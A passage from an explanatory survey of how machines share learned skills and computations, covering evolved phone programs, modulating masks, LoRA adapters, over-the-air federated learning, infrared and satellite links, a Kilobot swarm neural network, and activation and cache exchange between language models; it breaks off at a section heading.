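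Each program is a tree, and a branch can be a complete piece of logic, such as the rules for using GPS. The system can cut off a branch and attach it to another program, after checking that the branch produces the kind of value required there. If one phone has evolved good rules for GPS and another good rules for wifi, a descendant may combine the two. The check ensures only that the combined program is valid, and how well it works becomes clear when the phone runs it. Valencia and colleagues argue that cutting a neural network is much more likely to split a function, and that the outputs of a partial network may not suit the neurons that receive them.

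Valencia and colleagues tested two applications. One chose stories from news feeds. A program's fitness was the number of stories it displayed divided by the number the user wanted (capped at 1), multiplied by the share of displayed stories that the user opened. If the user wanted ten stories, the program displayed eight and the user opened six of them, the fitness was 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The other application switched between GPS, wifi and phone masts to find the phone's position, and its fitness combined accuracy with low power use.

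In the sharing experiments, two phones had ten programs each. Every five or ten generations, each phone sent copies of one to three randomly chosen programs to the other, which added them to its own. When the two phones had the same news preferences, the best program reached 90% fitness by generation 4 with exchanges and by generation 12 without them, averaged over 15 repetitions. Two phones try about 80 programs in four generations, fewer than the 120 that one phone tries in twelve. Unlike the pair of robot arms that learned to open a door at Google, the phones therefore seem to have needed less total practice as well as less time.

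Exchange also helped when the phones had different preferences, one for TechCrunch and Engadget and the other for Break Videos and Digital Trends. The average fitness typically dropped when the foreign programs arrived, and then the best program improved rapidly. Perhaps some of their logic, such as fetching enough stories, was useful whatever the feed. Or they may have helped simply by adding variety. To test this, the researchers added randomly generated programs instead. This didn't help the news application, so what the other phone had learned probably mattered there. The random programs may have helped with finding the phone's position, but differences in the starting populations make those results hard to interpret.

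The phones did not need to exchange their data, since a program can contain a variable for the user's location without the location itself. But a program can still reveal something about its owner. One that fetches stories from only two feeds, for example, suggests what its owner likes to read. Valencia and colleagues reply that the phones pick programs at random, so a program need not match its owner's preferences, and that the phones could broadcast programs without revealing the sender.

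### Masks on request

The phones and the robots in the pen sent pieces at random, whether or not the receiver needed them. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a machine can ask for the skill it lacks. The machines were programs that learned by trial and error in simulated environments. They all had the same network with the same fixed, random weights. A machine learned a task by finding a mask, a pattern that switches some of the weights off.

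To find the mask, the machine gives every weight a score and adjusts the scores during training. A weight keeps its value if its score is above 0 and counts as 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron has the fixed weights +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and all four of its inputs are 1. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) keeps only the positive weights and gives a sum of 1, while (0, 1, 0, 1) keeps only the negative ones and gives −1. In a large network, different masks can produce very different behaviour from the same weights.

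The machine stores a separate mask for each task, so learning a new task does not overwrite an old one. Ordinary networks often lose earlier skills when they train on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For a new task, the machine can also blend its existing masks with a new one, and training determines how much each contributes.

A machine looks for help when it changes tasks, and again after it has trained alone for a set time. The exchange has four steps:

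1. The machine sends every other machine a query with the number of the task and its own recent performance.
2. A machine that has met the task before and performs at least 10% better replies with its own result. The others do not respond.
3. The first machine picks the best reply and requests the mask from that machine alone.
4. The chosen machine sends the mask, and the first machine can use it immediately or continue to train it.

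If a machine scores 0.50 on a task and three others score 0.52, 0.60 and 0.90, only the last two reply, and the machine requests the mask from the one that scored 0.90. If every machine queries all the others once, twelve machines send 132 queries and a thousand send 999,000, because the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of machines. But queries are tiny, and each machine fetches at most one mask per round, so the large mask transfers grow only in proportion to the number of machines.

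A mask needs one bit per weight, so it is 1/32 the size of a network that stores each weight in 32 bits. In the experiments by Nath and colleagues, the machines sent the full scores instead, because a receiver with only the on-off pattern would have to reset the scores before it could train the mask further.

### How much faster a group learns

The main experiment had 16 tasks in which a machine had to navigate a branching tree of images to reach a reward. Groups of 4 and 12 machines trained on randomly chosen tasks. A separate machine collected masks from the whole group and tested them, but neither learned nor answered queries. The researchers compared each group with a single machine and averaged five runs. Early in training, the group of 4 performed up to about 4 times as well as the single machine, and the group of 12 up to about 12 times as well. These advantages then shrank as the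 single machine caught up. For most performance targets above about 30%, the group of 4 was more than 4 times as fast as the single machine, and the group of 12 more than 12 times as fast.

Twelve machines can be more than twelve times as fast as one in these tasks because, once one machine succeeds, the others can fetch its mask and skip the search. That search can take a long time, since a machine gets no reward or other sign of progress until it reaches the correct end of the tree. In a second experiment, with only three tasks in a grid of walls, the groups gained much less speed. The single machine and the group of four got stuck on poor solutions, but the group of twelve did not.

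Nath and colleagues also ran groups of other sizes, once each. The speed-ups in the table are the single machine's time divided by the group's time, and 50% and 70% are levels of performance over all the tasks.

| Machines | Tasks | Speed-up to 50% | Speed-up to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
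| 4 | 16 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Larger groups had larger speed-ups, but for groups of 16 and 32 the speed-up was clearly less than the number of machines. The single run with 4 machines and 16 tasks also shows a smaller gain than the main experiment, so these figures are only a rough guide. A group of 32 uses 32 times as much computing power as a single machine, so a speed-up below 32 saves time but not computation.

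The system worked well despite bad connections. In another experiment with 12 machines and 16 tasks, the researchers randomly cancelled a share of the queries, which had the same effect as losing the connection. The averages per machine were as follows.

| Share of queries cancelled | Queries sent | Masks transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,706 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 1,356 | 27.5 |
| 75% | 674 | 25.0 |
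| 95% | 136 | 15.9 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

When 95% of the queries were cancelled, more than half the masks still got through. Most queries lead to no transfer anyway, because no other machine does sufficiently better, and a machine whose query is cancelled keeps training and asks again later. The group's performance did not suffer much until communication stopped completely. However, the experiment did not include connections that broke off halfway through a large mask, which would waste much more time than a cancelled query. Most of the tests ran on a single server, though a group of four machines in two countries did not appear slower than four in one place.

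The machines can use each other's masks only because they all have the same underlying network. If the second neuron handles negative inputs in network A but positive inputs in network B, a mask that switches it off has a different effect in each. The machines must also agree on what the tasks are. In the experiments, the researchers supplied a number for each task, but two delivery robots that meet different doors have no such number to identify whether they face the same task.

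### The programme behind the masks

The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded the work on masks under a programme called Shared Experience Lifelong Learning. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the programme's aims. Machines should keep learning throughout their working lives, learn new skills without losing old ones, and exchange what they have learned without a central authority. "The edge" refers to small computers near the sensors and motors, such as those in phones and robots, as opposed to large data centres.

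One of their examples is a Mars mission, where a message and its reply take 6 to 40 minutes in total. A rover there can't wait for engineers on Earth to retrain it whenever the ground changes, but it could fetch a skill from another rover or an orbiter nearby. The programme's researchers also worked on systems that help radiologists find anatomical landmarks in scans, and on robots that warn one another about disastrous actions so that each doesn't have to make the same mistake.

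Soltoggio and colleagues also compare two ways of deciding when to share. A machine can broadcast each new skill as soon as it learns it, which spreads the skill quickly but may flood the network with skills that no other machine needs. Machines can instead share skills only on request, which avoids this problem, but a machine may miss a useful skill because it didn't request it.

A group of this kind holds more skills than any one of its members. Under the mask protocol, however, a machine stores masks only for tasks it has met, so a rare skill disappears if the only machine that has learned it breaks down. Soltoggio and colleagues expect a group that loses some machines to lose only a limited part of its knowledge, which is plausible when several machines have copies of each skill. Their charts of how a group should outperform a single machine draw on the programme's experiments but are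 sketches, not measurements.

### Adapters and skill libraries

Large language models have a widely used counterpart to masks, the adapter. Soltoggio and colleagues note that engineers developed adapters to train large models efficiently for particular tasks, but that adapters could also transfer a skill between machines with the same model. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights between two layers form a grid, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 16.8 million weights. Instead of storing a change for each weight, LoRA stores two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers. The machine multiplies the thin grids to get a full-sized grid of changes, which it adds to the original weights. The adapter is 256 times smaller than the grid it changes, but it can't represent every possible change.

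An adapter is trained for a particular model and may not work in another. Suppose an adapter for network A adds 1 to the "out" weight of the first hidden neuron. A then doubles positive inputs and leaves negative ones as they are, so 3 becomes 6 and −2 stays −2. In B, the same adapter changes the first neuron's "out" weight from −1 to 0, so 3 stays 3 and −2 becomes 0. The file loads without an error in both networks, but only A gets the intended skill. A manufacturer that replaces the model in its robots may therefore have to retrain every adapter built for the old one.

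*Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes a method that compares the weights of two language models and converts an adapter for one into changes for the other without further training. On several reasoning tests, the converted adapters improved the second model by at most about 5% in relative terms. This modest gain suggests that an adapter can sometimes be useful outside its original model.

Robots face a further obstacle because their bodies differ as well as their networks. In *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) propose that a team of robots keep three shared records: a memory of the surroundings, a list of tasks in progress, and a library of skills. The library would note which type of robot each skill had worked on and in what conditions. A new robot would read the records and load the skills that suit its body. Each robot would still handle its own movements and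 safety checks.

Yan and colleagues describe an earlier project, RoboEarth, that let robots upload and search for maps, object models and "action recipes". More recent systems revise their skills based on how previous attempts went, but they mostly change written procedures, program code or notes on failures. A shared written procedure is only a message under the test for learned content. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a really new physical ability still requires data collection, retraining and checks on the particular body.

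Their own experiment tested the shared memory, not the skill library. In a navigation task, a newly added robot benefited from what the rest of the team had recorded about the surroundings. Sharing a skill would be harder. A robot with a two-fingered gripper and one with a suction cup could both follow the same steps for emptying a crate, but neither could use the other's trained grip control.

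## Sending learned content by radio and light

Robots, vehicles and phones usually send an adapter or a mask to another machine by radio. Radio signals mix when they arrive together on the same frequency, so ordinary radio systems keep them apart. In over-the-air computation, the machines deliberately send at the same moment so that their signals add up and the receiver gets the sum directly. A server doing federated averaging needs only this sum.

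### Taking turns and sending together

In ordinary digital radio, machines take turns. Suppose that sending one number on one frequency takes one time slot. If K machines have d numbers each, they need about K × d slots, so five machines with 29,034 weights each need 145,170. With over-the-air computation they need only about d slots, or 29,034, because all five send their values for the same weight in the same slot. Fifty machines would need the same number of slots. However, faults in the radio link affect the learning much more directly with this method, according to *Non-Coherent Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2026).

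Digital radio protects the numbers better. The sender turns each number into bits and adds check bits, so the receiver can detect most errors and ask for the data again. Digital transmission also works over almost any network. *Beyond Assumptions* (2025) describes six Raspberry Pi computers running federated averaging over Ethernet, wifi or 5G. Over-the-air computation needs control of the radio wave, which ordinary wifi doesn't give. *Hidden in Rounds* (2026) points out that wifi devices send separate packets and wait when they detect another device sending.

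When the machines send together, the receiver gets

received = g₁ × s₁ + g₂ × s₂ + … + g_K × s_K + noise

where s_k is the value that machine k sends and g_k is its channel gain, the factor by which its signal grows or shrinks on the way compared with some reference strength. To cancel the gain, each machine divides its value by its own gain before sending. The table shows this for three machines that want to share the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7.

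| Machine | Value to share | Gain | Value sent | Contribution on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The receiver gets 1.3 plus noise, and dividing by 3 gives the plain mean of about 0.43. To get the weighted mean that federated averaging uses, each machine first multiplies its value by its share of the examples. If the machines didn't correct for their gains, the sum would be 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.9, and the machine with the best connection would contribute most of it.

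### Why the waves have to line up

A radio signal is a wave, so its timing matters as well as its strength. If the third machine's wave arrives half a cycle late, its peaks meet the troughs of the other two. Its 0.7 then counts as −0.7, and the receiver gets 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.1 instead of 1.3. At 1.8 gigahertz, one wave is about 17 centimetres long, so a robot that rolls about 8 centimetres towards the receiver can reverse the sign of the number it sends.

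Smaller errors distort the sum less. Engineers measure phase, the position within a cycle, as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. With a phase error of 90 degrees, the third machine would add nothing to the sum, and with an error of 20 degrees it would still add 0.66.

The receiver could measure and undo the shift in a single sender's signal, but when there are several senders, each signal has its own shift and no single correction fits them all. Şahin (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Distributed Phase Synchronization for Coherent Signal Superposition*, concludes that the senders have to adjust their signals in advance. His method finds the right adjustment using pilots, signals that both sides know beforehand. Suppose the phase turns by 50 degrees on the way from the receiver to a machine and by 80 degrees on the way back.

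1. The receiver sends a plain pilot. The machine measures a turn of 50 degrees.
2. The machine replies with a pilot that it has turned by the same 50 degrees. It turns by another 80 on the way, so the receiver measures 130.
3. The receiver sends a pilot turned by −130 degrees. It turns by +50 on the way, so the machine measures −80.
4. The machine turns its data by −80 degrees. The path adds 80, and the data arrive at 0.

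Any fixed offset between the machine's oscillator (the part that generates its wave) and the receiver's adds to the angle in one direction and subtracts from it in the other, so it cancels out. Once every machine has gone through these steps, all the signals arrive in phase.

Each machine needs its own reply and feedback, so the preparation takes longer as the group grows. With Şahin's formulas and settings, 20 machines need about 2.7 milliseconds to align and then compute 100 sums on one frequency. Sending 8-bit numbers in turn would take about 67 milliseconds. For one sum, however, aligning takes 0.84 milliseconds, while taking turns takes only 0.67. Over-the-air computation saves time only if the machines can send many numbers before they must align again.

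The machines can't send indefinitely, because their oscillators run at slightly different speeds. In Şahin's calculations, with typical differences of about 32 cycles a second at 1.8 gigahertz, the phase error reaches 20 degrees after about 80 numbers on each frequency. With differences of 10 cycles a second, the machines can send about 200. These oscillator differences mattered more than movement at walking pace. He also had two ordinary radios send test signals at the same time, using a ramp and a sine wave rather than learned content, and the signals added up in phase.

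*Over-the-Air Computation for Imperfectly Synchronized Multi-View Semantic Communication* (2026) uses a simpler method that needs only one bit of feedback. Every sender changes its phase slightly at random, and the receiver reports whether the combined signal became stronger. If it did, the senders keep their changes; otherwise they undo them. The combined signal is strongest when the phases align (three signals of strength 1 add up to 3 when aligned, but only 1 when one is reversed), so the senders gradually find the alignment without measuring any of the signal paths. They must make a series of trial transmissions before they can send any data.

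### Weak signals and noise

Dividing by the gain takes a lot of power when the gain is small. If the first machine moves behind a wall and its gain drops from 0.5 to 0.05, it has to send 4 instead of 0.4 to deliver its 0.2. Ten times the signal strength takes a hundred times the power, which a small radio may not have.

Suppose no machine can send a value above 1. All three could then send a quarter of their usual values. The receiver would get 0.325 and multiply it by 4 to recover 1.3, but this would also quadruple the noise. Or the group could leave out the first machine and average the other two, which gives 0.55 instead of 0.43. *Energy-Efficient Over-the-Air Federated Learning via Pinching Antenna Systems* (2026) describes a scheme with both options. The server chooses which machines take part, each machine scales its value within a power limit, and the server rescales the sum. Leaving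 out machines with weak signals is risky if they also have unusual data. For example, a delivery robot in a basement may be the only one that has learned to drive in the dark.

Noise distorts the mean less in a large group. If the noise adds 0.06 to the sum, it shifts the mean of three machines by 0.02, but the mean of 300 by 0.0002. This assumes that all the signals arrive at full strength, which becomes harder to ensure as the group grows.

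Some schemes do not rely on the senders to correct for their channels. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang, 2025) also describes "blind" schemes, which leave the correction to the receiver, and weighted schemes, which adjust how much each contribution counts in the learning. A receiver with many antennas, for example, gets a differently mixed sum at each antenna, which gives it more information than the single sum in Şahin's argument.

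### Votes instead of sums

Machines can avoid aligning their phases by sending votes. *A Demonstration of Over-the-Air Computation for Federated Edge Learning* (Sahin, 2022), an earlier paper by the same engineer, reports an experiment in which five radios about 5 metres from a server trained a network with 29,034 weights to recognise handwritten digits. For each weight, a machine used its training to vote for an increase or a decrease by sending a signal on one of two frequencies. The server compared the energy on the two frequencies, and every machine then moved the weight by a small fixed step in the winning direction.

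Voting discards the size of each change. In the federated averaging example, the weighted mean raised the weight because the machine with most of the examples computed an increase. A majority vote would lower it because the other two machines computed a decrease.

When all five machines had examples of every digit, the network reached 97.5% accuracy. When each had only six of the ten digits, accuracy fell below 80%. Only one machine had zeros and only one had nines, and the network learned these two digits poorly. Accuracy rose to 95% when machines could abstain from voting on a weight if their own training called for hardly any change. Machines with little left to learn then no longer outvoted the one that still had more to learn.

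The timing of these cheap radios varied by about a microsecond. That is 1,800 cycles at 1.8 gigahertz, so their waves could not have been reliably added in phase. Pilot signals can be used to correct for a constant delay, but not for one that changes unpredictably with each transmission. The votes took only about 5 milliseconds of each round of roughly 1.6 seconds, most of which the researcher had set aside for processing. If the five machines had taken turns, each round would have lasted at most about 20 milliseconds longer. The experiment shows that radio votes can train a network, but sending them simultaneously saved very little time with five machines.

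The 97.5% is a little below the 99% that McMahan and colleagues reached in simulation with error-free exchanges. Their network and training data were different, so the gap doesn't measure the damage done by the radio link.

### Adding real updates by radio

Pradhan, Koc and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Demonstration of Over the Air Federated Learning for Cellular Networks*, added the machines' actual updates over the air. They placed the radios 20 metres from the receiver and used a 5G-compliant signal format. Each machine used pilot signals to estimate its channel, then divided its update by that estimate. One of the networks they trained classified objects, and another estimated radio channels.

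The machines sent the changes in their weights rather than the weights themselves, because this made learning steadier in the presence of noise. The researchers also chose training settings that kept the changes similar in size. If one weight changes by 1 and most others by 0.001, a radio that scales everything to fit the largest change will send the small ones so weakly that noise obscures them.

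They report that, under specific experimental conditions, the networks performed as well as those trained over digital links. For five machines, they also report that radio spectrum use was 43 times more efficient and energy use 7 times more efficient. Having all five machines send at once instead of taking turns would explain only a factor of five in spectrum use. The rest probably depends on the digital format used for comparison, since a digital link may need several signals to send one weight, while theirs sent two weights in each signal. A digital system that rounded its weights more heavily would narrow the gap.

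The radios in this experiment got their timing from a shared clock system, but a fleet of moving robots would need a wireless replacement. In the WNCG interview *Pioneering Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, Pradhan lists self-driving vehicles and factory robots among the intended uses, while his colleague Kaushik Chowdhury calls the demonstrations so far simplified. Much of the work on moving machines still relies on simulation, including *Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Mobile Wireless Networks* (2026). In 2025 Şahin wrote that no communication standard or commercial system had yet used over-the-air computation.

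### Too many weights for the radio

Large networks also have too many weights to send in one batch. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues estimate in *Timely Parameter Updating in Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025) that a typical system can send up to about 100,000 separate values before the channel changes. Many image networks have tens of millions of weights. The model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the internet would need about 720,000 batches of that size for a single exchange.

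To send less data, each participant in that run sent only its largest changes. That doesn't work directly over the air, because the signals in a slot must all refer to the same weight. If one machine sends its change to weight 12 while another sends its change to weight 80, their sum is meaningless. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the server choose one list of weights for all the machines in each round.

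The server fills part of the list with the weights that have waited longest for an update, because choosing only those with the largest recent changes would leave some waiting a very long time. In one setting, each round covers 10% of the weights, made up of the 7.5% with the largest recent changes and another 2.5% that have waited longest. Covering the remaining 92.5% at 2.5% a round takes 37 rounds, so no weight has to wait longer than that. In simulations with 50 machines, the researchers report accuracy gains of more than 30% over choosing by size of change alone.

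They also tested the method with two radios about 1.5 metres from a server, using a network of 109,402 weights that recognised handwritten letters. The machines sent votes on 20% of the weights in each round. As in the simulations, the mixed list did better than the alternatives. But the method's main advantage comes with large groups, and this test used only two machines and a network nearly small enough to send in one batch.

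### A sum without its parts

With over-the-air computation, the receiver gets only the sum of the machines' updates, not the individual updates. A sum of 1.3 could come from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, or from 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1. If the machines transmitted in turn, the server would receive each update separately, though it could discard them after adding them.

Adding the machines' updates together helps protect privacy, since one machine's update can reveal what its user typed. The protection is weak in very small groups. If only two machines take part and the server sends them the sum, either machine can subtract its own value to find the other's.

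Receiving only the sum also makes faulty updates harder to detect. If the third machine sends 10 times its proper value, the server gets 0.2 + 0.4 + 7 = 7.6. The server may detect that the total is unusually large, but it can't identify the machine responsible or remove only that machine's part. The 72-billion-weight run relied on a program that checked participants' changes and left some out, which would be impossible with only their sum. A vote limits how far one machine can push a weight in a single round, though a machine that transmits too strongly could still count as more than one vote.

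The pilots can show which machines took part and how strong their signals were, but not what each one contributed. Unless each machine records what it sends, it will be difficult to prove later which of them caused a harmful change.

### Infrared between small robots

Some robots use light instead of radio. The eight robots that evolved in a pen sent learned weights to one another by infrared, one weight at a time and over less than about 4 centimetres.

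Kornienko and Kornienko (2005) describe their Jasmine robot in *IR-based Communication and Perception in Microrobotic Swarms*. It is about 3 centimetres long and has six infrared channels, each covering 60 degrees, with a range of 10 to 20 centimetres. They chose infrared over radio because a radio range of several metres would carry every local message to the whole swarm, and a hundred robots sending at once would interfere with one another. The six separate channels also let a robot tell which direction a message came from.

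The link carries about 1,000 bits a second, in packages of 8 bits plus one check bit. That would be plenty for the robots in the pen. Each of their weights had 16 possible values, which takes 4 bits, and 2 more bits identify which of the four weights to replace, so the message fits in one package. Sending the digit recogniser's 29,034 weights at 16 bits each would take nearly eight minutes, even without check bits or confirmations, and two robots would have to stay within 20 centimetres of each other all that time.

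Infrared signals still interfere with each other when several nearby robots send at once. Narrower channels reduce this interference, which is why the Jasmine robot has six channels instead of four. Sunlight and filament lamps can also blind the sensors. Kornienko and Kornienko used the links to send messages about things like energy sources and dangers, not learned content.

### Lamps and lasers

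A visible-light link varies the brightness of an LED lamp too quickly for people to notice, and a light sensor reads the changes as bits. The light stays within the room, so lamps in neighbouring rooms don't interfere, but a person walking past can block it. The link is much faster than the Jasmine robot's infrared. A warehouse could in principle use its ceiling lamps to send an adapter to every robot below, but it is unclear whether anyone has sent a trained network this way.

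Brightness also adds up without the phase problem, since two ordinary lamps shining on one sensor don't cancel each other. Machines could therefore sum values with light, but they would first have to add a fixed amount to every value, because a lamp can't emit negative brightness.

Lasers between satellites cover far greater distances. *Satellite Edge Artificial Intelligence with Large Models* (2025) reports that they carry several to tens of gigabits a second, compared with several hundred megabits to a few gigabits for radio links to the ground. Those radio links usually last only a few minutes at a time. The table compares the three kinds of light link.

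| | Infrared between small robots | Visible light from lamps | Lasers between satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 to 20 centimetres | Usually within a room | Up to thousands of kilometres |
| Data rate | About 1,000 bits a second | Megabits to gigabits a second, depending on equipment | Several to tens of gigabits a second |
| Line of sight | Needed, within a wide angle | Usually needed | Needed, with very precise aim |
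| Main source of trouble | Other robots, sunlight, filament lamps | Sunlight, other lamps, obstacles | Movement between orbits |
| Learned content | Sent, one weight at a time | Unclear | Proposed |

### Training across satellites

Satellites that photograph the Earth collect more data than they can easily send down, so training a network on board and sharing only the updates is attractive. A laser could send an adapter to the next satellite in well under a second. A five-minute ground contact at 1 gigabit a second could carry about 19 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need more than 50 contacts.

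Satellites are difficult to keep connected. *Graph Theory Meets Federated Learning over Satellite Constellations* (2025) explains that satellites in the same orbit follow one another and can keep their lasers aligned, while those in different orbits meet only briefly and at changing relative speeds. Each Starlink satellite has four laser terminals, so the choice of which neighbours to point them at also matters. The paper proposes combining the updates within each orbit first, then having selected satellites send the results to the ground. If one satellite sends the combined result for an orbit of 20, the ground station receives one model instead of 20.

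The survey *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) lists several designs of this kind, including one in which satellites keep training while out of contact. It also notes that operators have stricter requirements for checking updates than on Earth. A bad update could disable a satellite that no engineer can reach. *CroSatFL* (2026) proposes relying more on the lasers and less on crowded ground stations, but notes that the power, cooling and memory available for training are limited and vary over time.

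These are designs for satellites that could learn together, and it is not clear that any constellation has yet trained a shared network in orbit. The lasers are already fast enough to exchange adapters. A real test would also have to show that satellites can spare the power to train and that operators will trust what the satellites learn.

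## Sharing a computation while it runs

A satellite that has received an adapter can keep using it without contacting the sender again. Machines can also share their activations, which are useful only for a moment. One machine does part of a computation and passes its activations to another, which continues from there. This lets a single computation run across several machines without changing their weights.

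Two robots can run the two-pixel edge detector this way. Suppose robot 1 has a light sensor on the left, and robot 2 has one on the right and also runs the neuron, with weights of +1 and −1. When the left is bright and the right is dark, robot 1 sends its reading of 1, and robot 2 computes 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1. Neither robot could detect the edge alone, because each measures only one brightness. Robot 1 hasn't passed on a skill and has to send a new reading whenever the light changes. If the message is lost, robot 2 computes 0 and misses the edge.

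### A neural network spread over 316 robots

Michael Otte, an engineer at the University of Maryland, built a much larger network of this kind from as many as 316 small robots. He presented the work in 2016 and published a longer article in 2018. According to *Distributing a neural network among the robots of a swarm*, a blog post that reproduces the 2018 article's abstract, each robot holds "a slice of neurons" and connects them wirelessly to those of nearby robots.

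The robots, called Kilobots, are 3.3 centimetres tall. They move at about 1 centimetre a second and send 9-byte infrared messages to neighbours within 10 centimetres, according to *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022), which describes another experiment with Kilobots. Each has one light sensor, which measures one brightness, so a single robot under a projected picture can't tell what the picture shows. The University of Maryland's *It takes a swarm* (2018) describes the experiment, in which the swarm had to tell a peace symbol from a biohazard symbol, then form a smiling face for the peace symbol or a frowning face for the biohazard symbol.

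All the robots run the same program, which goes through these steps:

1. Each robot picks a random identity number that differs from its neighbours' numbers, and calibrates its light sensor.
2. It finds out which robots are within reach and links its neurons to theirs, with random weights.
3. A person uploads the training pictures and the desired responses by projecting light onto the swarm.
4. The robots train the shared network by backpropagation.
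5. They feed in their current light readings, and each robot gets the network's answer.

The upload takes place after the robots are in position, so nobody has to know in advance what they will need to recognise.

During training, the robots also send error values to each other. Suppose robot 2's output falls 0.8 short and its weight on robot 1's signal is 0.2. Robot 2 sends back 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and robot 1 uses this number to adjust its own weights. The Kilobots broadcast their neurons' outputs and these error values for every training picture, splitting each batch over several messages because of the 9-byte limit.

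Some messages get lost, and a robot that misses them falls behind in its training. This affects other robots because a Kilobot's neurons take their inputs from neurons in other robots. A robot that gets far ahead fits its weights to signals that will change as its neighbours catch up. Otte therefore labelled every signal with the number of training steps its sender had completed, and a robot that got 100 steps ahead of its neighbours paused until they caught up. The four robot arms that practised on doors didn't have to wait for one another, because each had a complete copy of the network.

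Each robot stopped training when its own error fell below 5%. This doesn't mean the swarm formed the right face 95% of the time, because the robots still had to agree on an answer and move into place.

The links break when the robots move apart, so the swarm had to settle on an answer before any robot set off. Otte gave the network an extra answer, "continue training", as the correct response to plain grey light, which he projected while the robots trained. When a robot's answer changed to something else, the robot held still for a set time and moved only if the answer hadn't changed back. It also broadcast its decision, and any neighbour that received the message joined in. The broadcasts prevented half the swarm from making a smile while the other half made a frown, but one robot with a wrong answer could set off all the others.

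Depending on where it started, a robot might next become part of an eye or the mouth. Some robots attract others, which wander at random and stop when they come near an attracting robot. Andreychek writes in *When Robots Put Their Heads Together* that the robots "roughly" organise themselves into the face. Otte calls the network an "artificial group mind", though the name doesn't settle whether such a swarm is one agent.

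### Passing activations between language models

Language models that work together usually exchange text. The sender runs its whole network once for each token it writes, and the receiver then has to process the message from the beginning. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, had the sender pass activations to the receiver instead of writing a message.

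A language model holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer changes that list. Ramesh and Li ran the sender up to layer 26 and took its list for the last token of its text. They replaced the receiver's list for its last token at the same layer with the sender's, then ran the receiver's remaining layers as usual. Neither model needed further training.

In one test, the sender read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver, which had not seen it, had to name the country Alice was in. In another, the sender had tips about three companies and the receiver had to choose one to invest in. The sender and receiver were copies of the same Llama model, with either 3 or 8 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

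| | Countries, 3 billion | Tips, 3 billion | Countries, 8 billion | Tips, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 38.6 | 2 | 54.3 |
| Text message | 69 | 74.3 | 77 | 85.7 |
| Activations | 78 | 90.0 | 83 | 95.7 |
| One model reads both texts | 84 | 100 | 86 | 100 |

Replacing the receiver's list worked better than adding the two lists or taking their mean. With the smaller model, the sum scored only 34% on the countries. Ramesh and Li suggest that the sum is about twice as large as anything the next layer normally receives. They picked layer 26 partly because of its results on these same games, which had only 100 and 70 questions, so the scores probably overstate slightly how well the method works.

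Ramesh and Li also had the smaller model send activations to the larger one on ordinary test questions that both had read. Two copies of the same model would have had nothing to share, because the same weights and the same text give identical activations. Sending activations worked better than a debate in text on five of seven tests, equally well on law, and worse on school mathematics (64% against 75%). The largest relative gain was in formal logic, from 37% to 47%. They report that sending activations took less than a quarter as much computation as using text.

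The source of the gains is less clear. On their own, the two models scored 0% and 20% on the law questions, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so both probably often failed to answer in the required form. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the receiver phrased its answers rather than from anything it learned from the sender.

The message is the sender's list of 3,072 numbers, which takes up only about 6 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a radio link of 1 megabit a second could carry it in a twentieth of a second. But the method needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't provide if they offer their models only as an online service.

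### Translating a cache

A language model also keeps a cache of the text it has read. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model works on a new token, it computes another list, the query, and compares it with every stored key. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the computation.

Different models build different caches from the same question, so one model can't directly use another's. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a separate network, the fuser, to translate between them. For each layer, the fuser takes both caches, computes a correction and adds it to the receiver's cache. A gate switches the correction off in layers where it doesn't help. The language models don't change. In the main experiment, the two models had about 500 million and 600 million weights, and the fuser had 478 million.

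The next table gives the receiver's average score on four multiple-choice tests.

| How the receiver answered | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 |
| Alone, after further training | 41.5 |
| With a text message from another model | 42.6 |
| With the cache of an identical copy | 46.4 |
| With the cache of another model | 48.0 |

Using another model's cache beat exchanging text by more than 5 points. However, a cache from an identical copy of the receiver, which had read the same question and so had no extra information, brought 9.5 of the 11 points gained. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the fuser's training and the extra processing, and only about 1.5 points from the other model's contribution. The models that exchanged text had no comparable training.

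The gain in speed is easier to interpret. On one test, an answer took about 0.45 seconds with the cache and 1.6 seconds with text, where the sender first had to write 80 tokens. Fu and colleagues measured both times on a single chip, so they don't include sending anything over a network.

Replacing the receiver's cache with the translated one, instead of adding to it, lowered the average to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing.

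### What the receiver can use

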